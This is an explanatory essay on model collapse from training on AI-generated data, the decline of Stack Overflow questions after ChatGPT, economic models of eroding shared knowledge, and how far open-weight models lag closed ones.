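When people publish text that an AI wrote, the next model may train on it. Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data "collapse". *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) summarizes the early finding that quality eventually and inevitably declines if each model trains only on synthetic data from its predecessors.

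Errors accumulate when each model learns only from the previous model's output instead of the original data. Suppose a model estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements, with some sampling error. It then generates 1,000 artificial heights, a second model estimates the average from those, and so on. Each generation inherits the previous error and adds a new one of the same typical size, so the variance of the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

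Now suppose each model trains on all the data so far, including the original measurements. The newest batch makes up 1/g of the data for generation g, so it adds 1/g² of the original variance. The total, as a multiple of the original variance, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error variance when new data replace the old | Error variance when data accumulate |
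|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same levelling off when real and generated data accumulate, and argued that accumulation avoids collapse rather than delaying it. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reported that training on a mix of the two generally still causes collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse is worse in larger models when the generated data differ significantly from the real data.

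These findings partly concern different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. In the height example, the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first and still makes larger errors. If all the data had been real, its error variance would have been 0.01 instead of 1.63. Accumulation keeps the errors from growing without limit, but the generated data add no information about the population. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that results about the proportion of real data do not prove that collapse is inevitable.

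All these calculations assume that the truth stays the same. If average height changes, old measurements become misleading, and keeping the original data does not help.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that training on a mixture of generated data and newly collected real data avoids collapse if the real data have enough weight. In the height example, suppose each generation gives equal weight to 1,000 new measurements and 1,000 artificial ones from the previous model. The error variance settles at 0.67, which is lower than the new measurements would give alone, because the previous model carries information from earlier measurements. Copying is useful in this example as long as new measurements continue to be collected.

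### Fewer questions in public

For programming, much of that measuring used to happen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT is limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Relative to these, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted questions with an accepted answer, which fell from 212,775 to 157,187, or 26%. It compared only the periods before and after the release, so some of that drop may have had other causes.

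*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which questions disappeared, using an AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from a third of the total to about 7% within three years of ChatGPT's release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics that already had many questions on the site, where a model had plenty to learn from.

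People therefore seem to ask the AI about what it does well and other people about the rest, as a sensible learner would. But the share of advanced questions could rise while their number fell. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too.

Many of the lost basic questions probably already had answers on the site, so losing them may do little harm. But old answers may be wrong for a new version of a programming tool. If people take basic questions about the new version only to an AI that learned from those answers, nobody posts the correction.

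What people find out may now also stay in private conversations with an AI. A developer that trains on these conversations can learn from them, but other developers and the public cannot. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, which centres on social interaction, has not seen a comparable decline, so people have not simply stopped taking part in online communities. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

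### Economic models of shrinking shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu and colleagues ask where such a decline could end. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to general knowledge. For example, an engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but would gain little from publishing a write-up that would help many others. An AI that gives good advice on individual cases gives people less reason to work things out themselves, so they add less to general knowledge.

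General knowledge in the model is a precision X, which is high when people's estimates of the general facts are accurate. It changes between generations according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

where E is what people's efforts add and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. With Σ² = 0.1, efforts that add 5 per generation keep general knowledge at 5. If people make half as much effort, it settles at 3.9. If they stop, it falls to 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0 over three generations.

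The decline can reinforce itself, because knowing one's own case is less useful when there is less general knowledge to apply to it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a society can settle permanently into having no general knowledge if effort responds strongly enough to its rewards. Roughly, a 1% fall in the reward for effort must reduce effort by more than 4%. Under that condition, a sufficiently accurate AI causes general knowledge to collapse, however much of it the society starts with.

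This outcome is worse than Rogers' result, where the fixed payoff of trial and error sets a floor. The economic model has no such floor, because people who try things for themselves rely on general knowledge that others have stopped supplying.

In the model, pooling people's discoveries better always raises welfare, but making AI advice more accurate raises it only up to a point. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, summarises the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who can work, use AI or do nothing. In that model, AI's effect on welfare depends on how strong the incentive to do the task would be without AI, and on how severely models degrade in that field.

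*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model of Acemoglu and colleagues on several grounds. The collapse in the model depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which nobody has measured. A cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic, and earlier technologies prompted similar alarms. The model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the last objection in an extension where an AI generates its own data. Their results still hold unless such data are a perfect substitute for human effort, although some general knowledge survives the collapse. AI-generated data may be a close substitute in mathematics, where AI systems have already published proofs that a program can check. They are probably a much weaker substitute in fields where research requires observing patients or customers.

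Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and that generations never overlap. Robbins argues that evolutionary anthropology identified the missing agent decades ago and that including it would change the results on stability. The title suggests that this agent is an older person who passes on knowledge. The idea is plausible but needs a calculation to support it, since Deffner and McElreath added overlapping generations to Rogers' model and found that mean fitness did not change.

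### Developers who pay for trials and developers who copy

AI companies can pay for reinforcement learning or distil another company's model, much as finches search for food or scrounge. The incentive to search is stronger when followers take longer to catch up. In an invented example, a company pays 30 for a training run and earns an extra 10 a month until a cheaper rival matches its model. If that takes four months, the company earns 40 and recovers the price of the run, but if it takes two, the company earns only 20 and would have done better to wait and copy. Likewise, a finch gains from searching if it can eat enough seeds before the scroungers arrive.

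Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to measure the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lag varies by model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that level.

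The lag may be longer than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, notes that such indices test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the software tools that developers train them to use. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

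These figures measure how far behind the followers are but don't show how they keep up. A four-month lag could come from distillation, published methods, or followers running their own trials with less computing power. Not all developers of open models are scroungers, since DeepSeek did its own reinforcement learning for R1. A company can also distil a rival's model and then improve the result through its own trials, as Ehn and Laland's refiner does, and could overtake the rival.

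A better test would measure how the gap changes when a leading developer keeps a new model to itself. Followers that depend on distilling that developer's models should then lose more ground than followers that run their own trials. The longer lag in cyber capabilities would be consistent with dependence on distillation if leading models refuse many cyber requests and so give rivals less to copy. But a longer lag would also be expected if good training environments for cyber tasks are expensive to build.

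So far, copying has not removed the incentive to pay for trials. In Epoch AI's table, the top score among closed models rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while capable open models were available for anyone to use. The table doesn't show how much more the leading companies would have spent if nobody could follow them so quickly. Having fewer companies pay for trials would not necessarily be a loss, since companies that run the same trials mostly discover the same things, but it would be a loss if the remaining companies also explored less.
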